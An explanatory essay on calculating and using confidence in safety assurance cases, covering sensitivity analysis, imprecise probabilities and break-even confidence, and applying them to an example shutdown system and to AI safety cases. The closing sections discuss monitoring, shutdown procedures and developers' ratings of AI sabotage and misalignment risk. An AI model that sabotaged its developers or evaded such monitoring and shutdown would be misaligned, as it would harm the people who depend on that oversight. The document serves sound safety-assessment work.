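The conditions for an informative what-if experiment follow from its purpose. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) distinguishes models used to predict from models used to explore. Bankes imagines the US Joint Chiefs of Staff commissioning a combat simulation to help them decide what to buy. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so analysts can run only a few cases and can't find out how far the results depend on the inputs. Its output is still used to justify spending millions of dollars.

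Engineers can trust a model's predictions if they have checked the model against experiments. When they can't, Bankes regards each run as an experiment on the model, which shows what its assumptions imply. He recommends building several small models, each for a particular question, and looking for facts that are true of all the plausible ones. For example, an option may come out best even when every doubtful assumption counts against it. The runs matter for the argument they support, and the output of any one run means little by itself.

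Most calculations of confidence in an assurance case are exploratory in this sense, because nobody can check whether a figure such as the 94% for the shutdown system S was right. They can still help, as in the earlier comparison, where static analysis remained a better choice than more tests of the same kind even under much less favourable assumptions.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

To explore properly, assessors have to calculate with ranges of probabilities. The general theory is called imprecise probability. Its central idea is that a probability need not be a single number, which *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) traces back to George Boole and Keynes. Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) covers the theory in full.

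Walley explains the two ends of a range using a ticket that pays £1 if a claim is true. The lower probability is the highest price a person would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which the same person would sell it. For heads on a coin known to be fair, both prices are 50p. For heads on a stranger's coin, a cautious person might pay at most 20p and sell for no less than 80p, and the gap between the two prices reflects how little they know about the coin.

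Robust Bayesian analysis applies Bayes' rule to such ranges. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) explains that someone who can't specify one starting belief can take a set of them, update each one and report the lowest and highest results. The chance of seeing the evidence can also be given as a range.

In the first example of Bayes' rule, a starting confidence of 80% and a one-in-four chance that faulty software would pass its tests led to 94% confidence in the software of S. Suppose the assessor can say only that the starting confidence is between 60% and 90%, and that faulty software would pass between 5% and 50% of the time. If fault-free software always passes, the extremes are:

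lowest: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75

highest: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.994

Confidence after the tests is therefore somewhere between 75% and 99.4%.

The same method works for Bayesian networks. Suppose every variable has two possible values, and replace one probability in the tables with x. Each way in which a result can come about uses that probability at most once, so the chance of the result has the form a + bx. A conditional probability is one such expression divided by another:

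(a + bx) / (k + mx)

A fraction of this form either never falls or never rises as x increases. So if the doubtful inputs can vary independently, trying every combination of the endpoints of their ranges will always find the lowest and highest answers. Ten doubtful inputs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost immediately. The number doubles with each further input, so large networks need better methods. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (Cozman, 2013) shows how to turn one version of the problem into linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value possible under a set of constraints.

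### Directions, rankings and crossing points

A range from 75% to 99.4% may be too wide to act on, but a comparison can hold across a wide range. Suppose the assessors of S can pay for one more piece of work. It could remove the remaining doubt about hazards A and B, or the remaining doubt about whether the hazard list is complete. They use the formula in which 0.5 stands for complete ignorance about S if the list is incomplete:

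confidence that S is safe = s × u + (1 − s) × 0.5

Here s is confidence in the list and u is confidence in the two subclaims combined. Removing the doubt about the list would add (1 − s)(u − 0.5), and removing the doubt about the hazards would add s(1 − u). The two gains are equal when s = 2u − 1.

If u is 95%, the crossing point is 90%, so work on the list gains more unless the assessors are already at least 90% confident that it is complete. If they can say only that u is between 90% and 99% and s is between 20% and 70%, the crossing point is at least 80%. That is above the whole range for s, so work on the list still gains more.

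Hafver and colleagues warn against using this formula. Their warning applies to a reported confidence of 73%, but it applies much less to the advice "work on the hazard list unless you are already very sure of it", because that advice doesn't require anyone to believe a particular figure.

### Reasons for the range

A ranking can change if the ranges change. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, use sensitivity analysis to find the weak points of a safety case. In one type of argument they consider, tests and formal verification independently support the claim that a system is fit for use. Confidence in the claim is:

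p × B + q × C − p × q × B × C

B is confidence in the tests and C is confidence in the verification. The factors p and q express how strongly each supports the claim. Guiochet and colleagues choose arbitrary values and get a confidence of 0.857. They then set each input to 0 and then to 1, keeping the others fixed. The table gives the results, calculated from their formula.

| Input | Starting value | Confidence if it is 0 | Confidence if it is 1 |
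|---|---|---|---|
| Tests (B) | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.949 |
| Support from tests (p) | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.898 |
| Verification (C) | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.916 |
| Support from verification (q) | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.916 |

Guiochet and colleagues plot such results as a tornado graph, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. Confidence in the tests has the longest bar, so it is the most influential input. They also applied the method to a rehabilitation robot. Its safety case became a network of 65 nodes, and a computer produced the tornado graph in a few minutes.

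Letting every input run from 0 to 1 treats all of them as equally uncertain. Suppose an audit of the test records justifies a value of B between 0.75 and 0.85, but nobody in the company understands the verification well enough to give C a range narrower than 0.2 to 1. Varying B now changes the result by about 0.05, while varying C changes it by 0.16. Verification has become the more important uncertainty, although the formula and the starting values are the same.

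Data can justify a range. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* gives a rule for turning r favourable and s unfavourable observations into an opinion. Belief is r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. Ten favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 10/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12, so the range runs from 83% to 100%. With 100 favourable observations instead of ten, it runs from 98% to 100%. The 2 is a common choice, and a larger number would make the range narrow more slowly.

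A reason does not have to involve data. In the test-oracle experiment, assessors could ignore values below 5% because a bad oracle should let more faults through than a correct one.

### Varying inputs together

Guiochet and colleagues acknowledge that a tornado graph can't show the effect of changing several inputs at once. In their example, confidence falls from 0.857 to 0.49 if the tests are worthless and to 0.72 if the verification is. If both are worthless, the formula gives zero, whereas subtracting the two separate drops would give about 0.35. The combined loss is larger because each argument partly makes up for the loss of the other. Both could realistically fail together, since in Littlewood and Wright's model one incorrect specification can undermine both.

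The Bayes' rule example has the same problem. Varying only the starting confidence across its range gives results from 86% to 97%, and varying only the figure for faulty software gives results from 89% to 98.8%. Both sets of results would satisfy an assessor who needed at least 80%. But when the two inputs vary together, confidence can be as low as 75%.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, prove geometrically that varying one factor at a time is inefficient. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain the proof with a cube whose three dimensions are the ranges of three inputs. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points visited lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which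 takes up about half of the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere takes up only 0.25% of the space, so at least 99.75% of the possible combinations are left unexplored.

The volume of input space missed by varying one input at a time doesn't by itself prove that anything important happens there. In a linear model, the effects of separate changes add up, so this method is enough. But in a Bayesian network of two-valued variables, the most extreme answers are at the corners of the space, where every input is at its minimum or maximum, and this method never tests those.

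Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, although fewer than one in ten had a model that was clearly linear. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) still describes it as the most common method. It is popular partly because it is easy to interpret. If only one input has changed, that input must be responsible for any change in the result.

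Some corners may be impossible or very unlikely. For instance, an assessor with little confidence in the developers may also think their tests are easy to pass, so combining the lowest starting confidence with the most demanding tests would make little sense. Assessors can leave out such combinations, but they should give a reason for this too.

### Varying the structure and the rule

In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby ran a what-if experiment on single argument steps with one, two, three or five subclaims and a side-claim. They used the product and the sum of doubts, which they recommended for general use until 2025. They concluded that a step with many subclaims needs strong confidence in each one, and that all the inputs need similar levels of confidence.

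In the table, confidence in every subclaim and in the side-claim is 0.90. The figures for the product and the sum of doubts are Bloomfield and Rushby's own. The figures in the last two columns come from applying rules in their 2025 report to the same inputs.

| Subclaims | Product | Sum of doubts | Average | Product of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
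| 3 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Each extra subclaim lowers confidence under the product of confidences and under the sum of doubts. The number of subclaims makes no difference under the average, and more subclaims raise confidence under the product of doubts. The lesson from 2022 therefore holds for a step that needs all its subclaims, unless their doubts overlap almost completely, but it doesn't apply to a step whose subclaims cover separate situations or offer alternative support.

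Another of their findings depends less on the choice of rule. A weak side-claim substantially lowers confidence under all four rules, as long as the step really depends on it. With five subclaims at 0.95, lowering the side-claim from 0.95 to 0.80 reduces the product from 0.74 to 0.62, the sum-of-doubts result from 0.70 to 0.55, the average from 0.90 to 0.76, and the product-of-doubts result from 0.95 to 0.80.

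Assessors also need to vary how much the subclaims overlap. In a 2025 example, Bloomfield and Rushby consider two subclaims that each remove some of the doubt about a parent claim, with 49% confidence in each. Combined confidence is 49% if the subclaims remove exactly the same doubts, 74% if they are independent, and 98% if they remove entirely different doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend what-if exercises when nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth.

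If the parent claim needed both subclaims to be true, its probability would instead range from 0%, if the two could never be true together, to 49%, if they were always true or false together. The two inputs of 49% are therefore compatible with almost any answer until somebody decides how the parent claim depends on the subclaims.

Changing the structure can also reverse a ranking that no change to the inputs reversed. The advice to work on the hazard list assumed 50% confidence that S would be safe if the list were incomplete. If that figure is zero, working on the list is still better. If it is 86.4%, as in Zhao and colleagues' network, and confidence in hazards A and B is 90%, the crossing point falls from 80% to 26%, so anyone more than 26% confident in the list should work on hazards A and B instead. Before spending the money, the assessors therefore need to ask how dangerous an overlooked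 hazard would probably be.

### Results that would change the next step

An experiment can meet the first four conditions and still be useless if its result cannot affect a decision. For example, if a standard obliges the developers to carry out static analysis, there is no point in calculating whether more tests would be better. Assessors can avoid wasted work by writing down, before they start, what they would do after each possible result.

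For example, suppose testing gives 95% confidence that no fault blocks the shutdown signal and static analysis gives 90%. Depending on how much the two overlap, their combined confidence is anywhere from 95% to 100%. If the assessors would accept 95%, they don't need to estimate the overlap.

If the assessors want 99% confidence, they can calculate how effective static analysis must be. Testing leaves 5% doubt, so static analysis must remove at least four-fifths of that doubt to reduce it to 1%. The engineers can investigate whether it does by planting faults that the tests are known to miss and counting how many the static analysis finds. If it finds nearly all of them, the assessors have better grounds for relying on testing and static analysis together, but if it finds only half, they need another kind of evidence.

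Guiochet and colleagues also point out that a tornado graph doesn't show which inputs would be easiest to improve. In their example, the tests have the longest bar, but money might be better spent on the verification. If the same amount could raise confidence in the tests from 0.80 to 0.85 or in the verification from 0.70 to 0.90, spending it on the tests would raise overall confidence by about 0.02, while spending it on the verification would raise it by about 0.04.

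### Calculations that others can repeat

Other people must be able to repeat the calculation in a what-if experiment. Rushby published the tables behind the 33.07% in the test-oracle experiment, and without them readers could not have discovered that the figure was wrong. Guo published a network without its probabilities, so nobody else can correct it or try other values in it.

Guiochet and colleagues' small example passes this test because they print the formula and all four inputs. Readers can even use these to correct an error in the description of the tornado graph, which gives the confidence before anything changes as 0.872. The inputs produce 0.857, which matches the figure given earlier in the paper. For the robot, the paper reports the size of the network but not the inputs, so readers can't check the result.

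A complete account of a what-if experiment includes the tables or formulas, the ranges and the reasons for them, and any combinations the assessors left out. Varying the inputs together also helps find mistakes, because it puts a model into states its builders never tried. According to Saltelli and colleagues, analysts who do this usually find errors in the model.

### Objections to using ranges

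A range is arguably as much a judgement as a single number, because someone has to decide that the starting confidence lies between 60% and 90% instead of between 50% and 95%. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) describes a procedure for getting such limits from an expert. The expert gives ranges for several probabilities or quantities, and the analyst looks for the smallest set of beliefs that satisfies them all. The less certain the expert is, the larger the set.

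This is still judgement, but a crossing point makes it easier. In the test-oracle experiment, an expert only has to say whether a bad oracle passes more than 5% of faulty software, which is much easier than choosing between 30% and 86%. The objection still holds when the crossing point falls where experts disagree. People can also be overconfident about ranges, as the seven engineers were about the embankment.

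A cautious assessor may choose very wide ranges to avoid overconfidence, but the result may then be uninformative. If the starting confidence can be anything from 0% to 100%, no number of successful tests will narrow that range, because Bayes' rule can't change a belief of exactly zero or one. A range from 1% to 99% does narrow. One test that a quarter of faulty programs would pass narrows it only to 4% to 99.7%, but ten independent tests of that kind raise the lower end to 99.99%.

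New information can even make a range of probabilities wider. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias out of sight, and reports only that they landed the same way up. Before the report, the chance that the fair coin shows heads is exactly 50%. Afterwards, it equals the other coin's chance of landing heads, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) mentions this effect, called dilation, as a kind of instability in robust Bayesian analysis. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* describes a related problem, in which results can be robust when the starting beliefs differ in a limited number of ways, but become brittle when the analyst fixes only a limited number of features of those beliefs and lets the rest vary.

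A wide range can still support a decision if all of it lies on the same side of the crossing point, as in the choice between the hazard list and hazards A and B. If the range extends to both sides, the assessors have learned that the decision depends on something they don't know. That is useful if they can collect more evidence, but otherwise the experiment doesn't help them choose.

An analyst who wants a particular answer can also choose the range that produces it. In the Bayes' rule example, the lowest result was 75%. Raising the lower limit on starting confidence from 60% to 70% increases it to 82%, which would satisfy a requirement of 80%. Few readers would notice such a small change. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's remark that modellers may "massage" their input uncertainties to avoid an inconveniently wide result. They recommend sensitivity auditing, in which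 the analyst checks whether anyone has exaggerated or understated the uncertainty in the inputs.

Assessors can also agree on the ranges before calculating anything, or ask people with no stake in the result to set them. Publishing the crossing point lets readers compare it with their own opinion, whatever range the analyst chose. For example, if half of all faulty programs would pass the tests, the result reaches 80% only when the starting confidence is at least 67%. These precautions don't prevent the analyst from leaving an awkward variable out of the model.

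What-if experiments also cannot reveal a hazard that nobody listed, such as a power cut during shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 method lets assessors add a claim labelled "something missing here" and choose a confidence for it. Varying that confidence shows how much the result depends on the omission but doesn't identify it.

Exploring a model may even distract people from what it leaves out. Bankes warns that analysts tend to represent in detail whatever they know how to model and ignore the rest. A team that has spent weeks varying the quality of a test oracle may feel that it has examined S thoroughly without having considered the power supply. To find the missing hazard, somebody has to look outside the model, for instance by reading the failure records of similar plants or asking the operators what has gone wrong before.

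## Whether a decision to deploy needs a number

An assessment ends in a yes-or-no decision. A regulator licenses the shutdown system S or sends it back, and an executive releases an AI model or holds it. A percentage is useful only if it helps someone make that decision. Barrett and colleagues describe a standard procedure for rational choice. The decision-maker lists the possible actions and their consequences, gives each consequence a value, estimates its probability under each action, and picks the action with the best expected result. This procedure needs probabilities, but they need not include an assessor's confidence in the whole argument. Developers have two established ways to decide without that figure.

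### A probability inside the claim

When a decision requires explicit numbers, Bloomfield and Rushby say the best approach is to make the probability part of the claim and argue for it. The top claim for S might be that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and the developers would support it with evidence and a theory of reliability that suits the system.

Suppose S has two channels, either of which can stop the reactor, and each fails on one demand in 100. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on one demand in 10,000. But if one channel failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a faulty shared sensor, both fail on about one demand in 900, and S narrowly misses its target. The developers can fix this by giving each channel its own sensors. A general rule for combining confidence would not have led them to the sensors. Barrett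 and colleagues consider this the main attraction of internal probabilities, which draw attention to the particular argument and to changes in the design.

Somebody still has to judge whether the claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish four kinds of claim:

- unconditional claims, such as "the implementation is correct"
- comparisons, such as "the new system is no less reliable than the old one"
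- rates, such as "reliability is better than x"
- claims about confidence, such as "95% confidence that reliability is better than x"

They say that assessors can add an external probability to any of the first three, but that it seems redundant for the fourth. An internal probability does reduce the need for an external one, but does not remove it if the internal figure rests on assumptions. For example, Littlewood's figure of 99% confidence after 4,602 successful tests depends on realistic tests and a perfect oracle. Assessors who are 90% sure that those conditions hold, and who give the claim no credit otherwise, have only about 89% confidence in it (0.9 × 0.99).

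### A standard in place of a figure

The other way is to follow a standard whose levels stand for risk targets. A developer who meets all of a level's requirements can claim its target without calculating confidence. Barrett and colleagues call this an indirect probabilistic assessment. IEC 61508 for industrial electronics, ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software all have such levels. Rushby (2016), in *Assurance Cases and their Evidence Arguments*, counts the DO-178C objectives at each level. Some require independence, meaning that the person who checks the work can't be the person who did it.

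| Level | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

Between Level A and Level D, the tolerable probability of failure rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, while the number of objectives falls from 71 to 26. Experience, rather than calculation, supports this link between probabilities and objectives. Rushby wrote in 2016 that no aircraft incident had come from a fault in implementing software, although several had come from faults in its requirements.

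However, Rushby says that "we don't really know why" the previous edition, DO-178B, worked, so it is hard to predict whether the same objectives will be enough when conditions change, for example when pilotless aircraft share the airspace. Revising DO-178B into DO-178C also took about a decade. A committee could draw up a list of objectives for frontier AI much faster, but nobody would know the risk at each level until many systems had followed the objectives and people had counted the failures.

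Even so, Rushby does not think every developer should write a case from scratch. He expects such cases to be unreliable because too few people challenge them. He suggests rewriting the standards as assurance cases, and mentions that Michael Holloway was already doing this for DO-178C. Developers would still have a list to follow, but they could see the reason for each objective and would know what they had to replace if they left one out.

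### Comparing grades of assurance

In a standard with levels, if the argument at Level A is compelling, the argument at Level D must be less so, and Rushby wants some measure of how much less. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on soundness at every level, so a verdict of "sound" does not measure the difference.

A calculated confidence might distinguish Level A from Level D, but the obvious calculation ranks them in the wrong order. Suppose that each DO-178C objective supplies one independent premise and that assessors are 99.9% confident in each. Multiplying these confidences gives 0.999⁷¹, or about 93%, for Level A's 71 objectives and 0.999²⁶, or about 97%, for Level D's 26. The Level D argument scores higher because it has fewer premises that could be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged that, under the rules they recommended at the time, removing part of an argument raises confidence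 in the top claim. They answered that the remaining steps become harder to justify.

Level D, for example, drops the low-level requirements, the detailed specifications between the high-level requirements and the code. The assessor must then accept a single leap from the high-level requirements to the code. In the simplified calculation, Level D scores lower than Level A only if confidence in that leap is below about 96%. It would probably be useful for engineers to discuss whether it is, but the ranking would then depend on their opinion of the leap and very little on the multiplication.

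### The confidence at which the decision changes

A better use for an external figure is in the earlier formula for overall risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from 2018 guidance by the International Atomic Energy Agency. With P as confidence in the argument:

total risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if the argument is wrong)

If the argument is wrong, the risk is an average over all the ways it could be wrong, including those in which the system is safe anyway.

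In the earlier example, with risks of one in 10,000 and one in 100, the total risk for S was about one in 1,700 at 95% confidence and one in 5,000 at 99%. S meets its target of one in 1,000 in both cases, so the regulator doesn't need to find out which confidence is correct, even though the two totals differ by a factor of three.

To find where the answer changes, set the total risk equal to the target and solve for P:

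break-even P = (risk if wrong − target) / (risk if wrong − risk if right)

For S, the break-even value is (0.01 − 0.001) / (0.01 − 0.0001), or about 91%. The regulator should approve deployment if P is above 91% and refuse if it is below. Used this way, the formula is a what-if experiment, and nobody has to defend a particular value of P. It also shows how the break-even value depends on the other inputs. In the following table, the target and the risk if the argument is right stay the same.

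| If the argument is wrong, S fails on | Confidence needed to meet the target |
|---|---|
| One demand in 500 | 53% |
| One demand in 100 | 91% |
| One demand in 10 | 99.1% |
| Every demand | 99.91% |

The last row is the worst case behind the inequality of Bishop and colleagues. In the first row, assessors who have examined the argument and found it sound are almost certainly more than 53% confident in it, so they can approve S without a figure. In the last row, no assessor could show that their confidence was 99.91% rather than 99.8%. Neither a verdict of "sound" nor an external probability would settle the decision there.

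In that situation, the developers can also make a mistaken argument less dangerous. Suppose S would fail on one demand in ten if its argument were wrong, so the regulator needs 99.1% confidence. Adding a separate manual shutdown that catches nine failures in ten, whether or not the argument is right, divides the risk of failure by ten in both cases. The regulator then needs only 90% confidence. Fitting the manual shutdown might be much easier than finding enough evidence to raise confidence from 90% to 99.1%.

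The target can also depend on the alternative to deploying S. If S is refused, an old system that fails on one demand in 500 might stay in use. If S would fail on one demand in 100 when its argument is wrong, then S is safer than that old system once confidence exceeds 81%. A regulator who compares S only with the official target of one failure in 1,000 would require 91% confidence and might keep the more dangerous system running.

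People who want confidence stated as a probability can reply that a regulator who approves deployment has judged P to be above the break-even value, even if nobody wrote that down. This is correct if the regulator accepts the formula and its other inputs, and it is a good reason to calculate and publish the break-even value. The regulator still doesn't need an exact value for P, because the decision depends only on whether P is above that value.

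The method's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong. Assessors know least about this input because it describes the system in circumstances that their argument was supposed to exclude. If all they can say is that S would then fail on somewhere between one demand in 100 and one in ten, the break-even confidence lies between 91% and 99.1%, and someone who is about 95% confident in the argument can't use it to decide whether to deploy. Testing the system may narrow that range with less effort than more work on the argument. A hundred representative demands without a failure, checked by a reliable oracle, would practically rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

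### A safety case about cyberattacks

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a case about AI misuse. They worked from a published template for an inability argument, the claim that an AI system is unable to cause a certain kind of harm. Developers can test whether a model helps with familiar cyberattacks, but not with attacks nobody has thought of yet, so the template relies on noticing those after release.

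The fragment they calculated supports the claim that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline. It has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting an attack.
- The system goes offline within one day of the top claim of the safety case becoming false.

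Each subclaim has its own evidence and side-claim. A seventh component, the side-claim for the whole step, states that the three activities follow one another without delay. The table gives the confidence figures in the example.

| Subclaim | Given the evidence | Side-claim | Multiplied together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Updating the safety case | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Going offline | 80% | 70% | 56% |

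Barrett and colleagues made up these inputs to illustrate the method, although Bloomfield and Rushby later call them estimates. Multiplying 48%, 81% and 56% gives about 22%. Including the side-claim about delays, at 80%, lowers this to 17%. The sum of doubts gives zero, because the doubts about the three subclaims (52%, 19% and 44%) add up to more than 100%. Zero is the lowest confidence consistent with these inputs when nothing is known about how the doubts overlap, so it does not mean that the claim is certainly false.

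The inputs were arbitrary, so a more informative calculation runs backwards. To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, with equal confidence in all seven components, the assessors would need about 99.3% in each one. The two rules agree here:

product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

This fragment is a small part of the case. If the whole argument needed ten fragments like it, all independent, 95% confidence at the top would require about 99.93% in each component. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about future events and a new technology, and one of the defeaters in their example supports this doubt. Attackers have used novel methods without any help from AI and remained undetected for weeks, which makes detection within a day hard to believe. Barrett and colleagues also point out that 95% might be far too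 low for a system that could do serious harm.

In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby reanalysed the fragment with their newer rules. They classify it as a conditional chain and argue that the wording of the subclaims already makes each figure depend on the success of the earlier steps. They therefore consider the product of about 22% exact, though it had previously looked like an approximation.

There are two reasons to doubt that it is exact, and the first concerns the inputs. The update has to happen within five days of detection, but we can't infer from that wording how confident assessors would be in the update after learning that detection works. Barrett and colleagues note that all three activities may depend on the same people and budget. Learning that one activity works would then raise confidence in the others. If learning that detection works raised confidence in the update from 81% to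 90%, and learning that both work raised confidence in the shutdown from 56% to 75%, the product would be 32%.

The second reason is that the parent claim can be true even if a subclaim is false. A developer who takes three days to detect an attack, two to update the safety case and one to shut the system down breaks the one-day limit on detection but still finishes in six days. The product is the probability that the developer meets all three limits, so it is only a lower bound on confidence in the seven-day claim.

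An internal probability would deal with the second problem. The developer could claim that at least 95% of novel attacks lead to a shutdown within seven days, and test the claim with drills. By the arithmetic for failure-free tests, about 60 successful drills would give 95% confidence in it. This claim is easier to test than one about "all" attacks, but the test works only if the drills resemble real attacks of a kind that nobody has seen before, and most of the doubt is now about that side-claim.

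Barrett and colleagues also use calculated confidence to decide which defeater to investigate first. They compare the long periods without detection with a second defeater, that managers under pressure to keep the system running might not follow the shutdown procedure. Each defeater gets a score:

score = (probability that the defeater is right + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort

All the inputs are again hypothetical. The detection defeater has a score of (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 ≈ 1.38 and the shutdown defeater (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the developer should look into detection first. The gains of 0.08 and 0.03 come from subtracting rounded figures and should be about 0.07 and 0.02, but this hardly affects the scores, which would be 1.25 and 0.81 even without the gains. Any sensible rule would put the detection defeater first, because it is more likely to be right, would take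 less effort to investigate and has a larger effect on confidence. A score would be more useful if neither defeater were ahead on all three counts, but it would then depend on how much weight the developer gave to each.

The total-risk formula is hard to apply to this case. S can do no worse than fail on every demand, but the damage from an unknown type of cyberattack has no obvious upper limit. Barrett and colleagues run into the same difficulty in applying Assurance 2.0, which requires them to assess the risk from any remaining doubt. They would have to predict the harm from attacks that are by definition unforeseen. They suggest relying more on resilience, which in the formula means limiting the damage when the argument is wrong.

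They conclude that confidence is difficult to quantify and could easily come out near zero for a finished version of the case. An executive could not use such a figure to judge how far to trust the case, and engineers could not use it to judge when they had done enough. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are most useful for comparisons and what-if experiments. A more realistic goal, they think, is for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how rigorously the developer has tried to reduce them. They still recommend the assessment process, because looking for weak components and defeaters improves the case.

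They propose a chart for executives that shows the quality of the evidence and the argument, the extent of scientific agreement, and the calculated confidence. In their example the calculated confidence is low, and they expect an executive to ask why. That would be awkward to answer if the figure were low mainly because many components had been multiplied together. A break-even value would be more helpful, since the executive could see from it how much confidence the decision needs. They also advise stating the chance of harm, as in "a 10% risk", because people take more risks when they hear "90% safe".

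### How AI developers and reviewers state confidence

Leading developers now publish arguments about the risks of their models, but they express the conclusions mostly in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) organises its discussion of sabotage by AI models around numbered claims about, for example, what people would expect from experience with earlier models and what tests of the current model found. In a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible".

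According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's next risk report, published in August, raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research and development as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, because models had become too capable for its best tests. These ratings rank the risks and show when the company has changed its mind. However, a reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether it means one in 50 or one in 5,000, or how firmly the company believes it.

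Outside reviewers judge the conclusion and the argument separately. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research and development was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, which is different from thinking the risk was high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) refers to METR's research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like those behind the argument. A percentage would not have solved that problem, because it would have depended on the same answers.

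A risk can also be low mainly because a model cannot yet do much harm. Barrett and colleagues thought in 2025 that an inability argument might be enough for the models of the time, but expected more capable models to need stronger kinds of argument. The total-risk formula shows why, because limited ability keeps down the risk if the argument is wrong but does not raise P, the confidence that the argument is right. When that risk is far above the target, a tenfold increase in it cuts the tolerable doubt to about a tenth, as the table for S shows between one demand in 100 and one in ten. If models become more capable, developers will therefore need more confidence in their arguments to justify the same decision, even if nobody finds a new fault in the existing ones.
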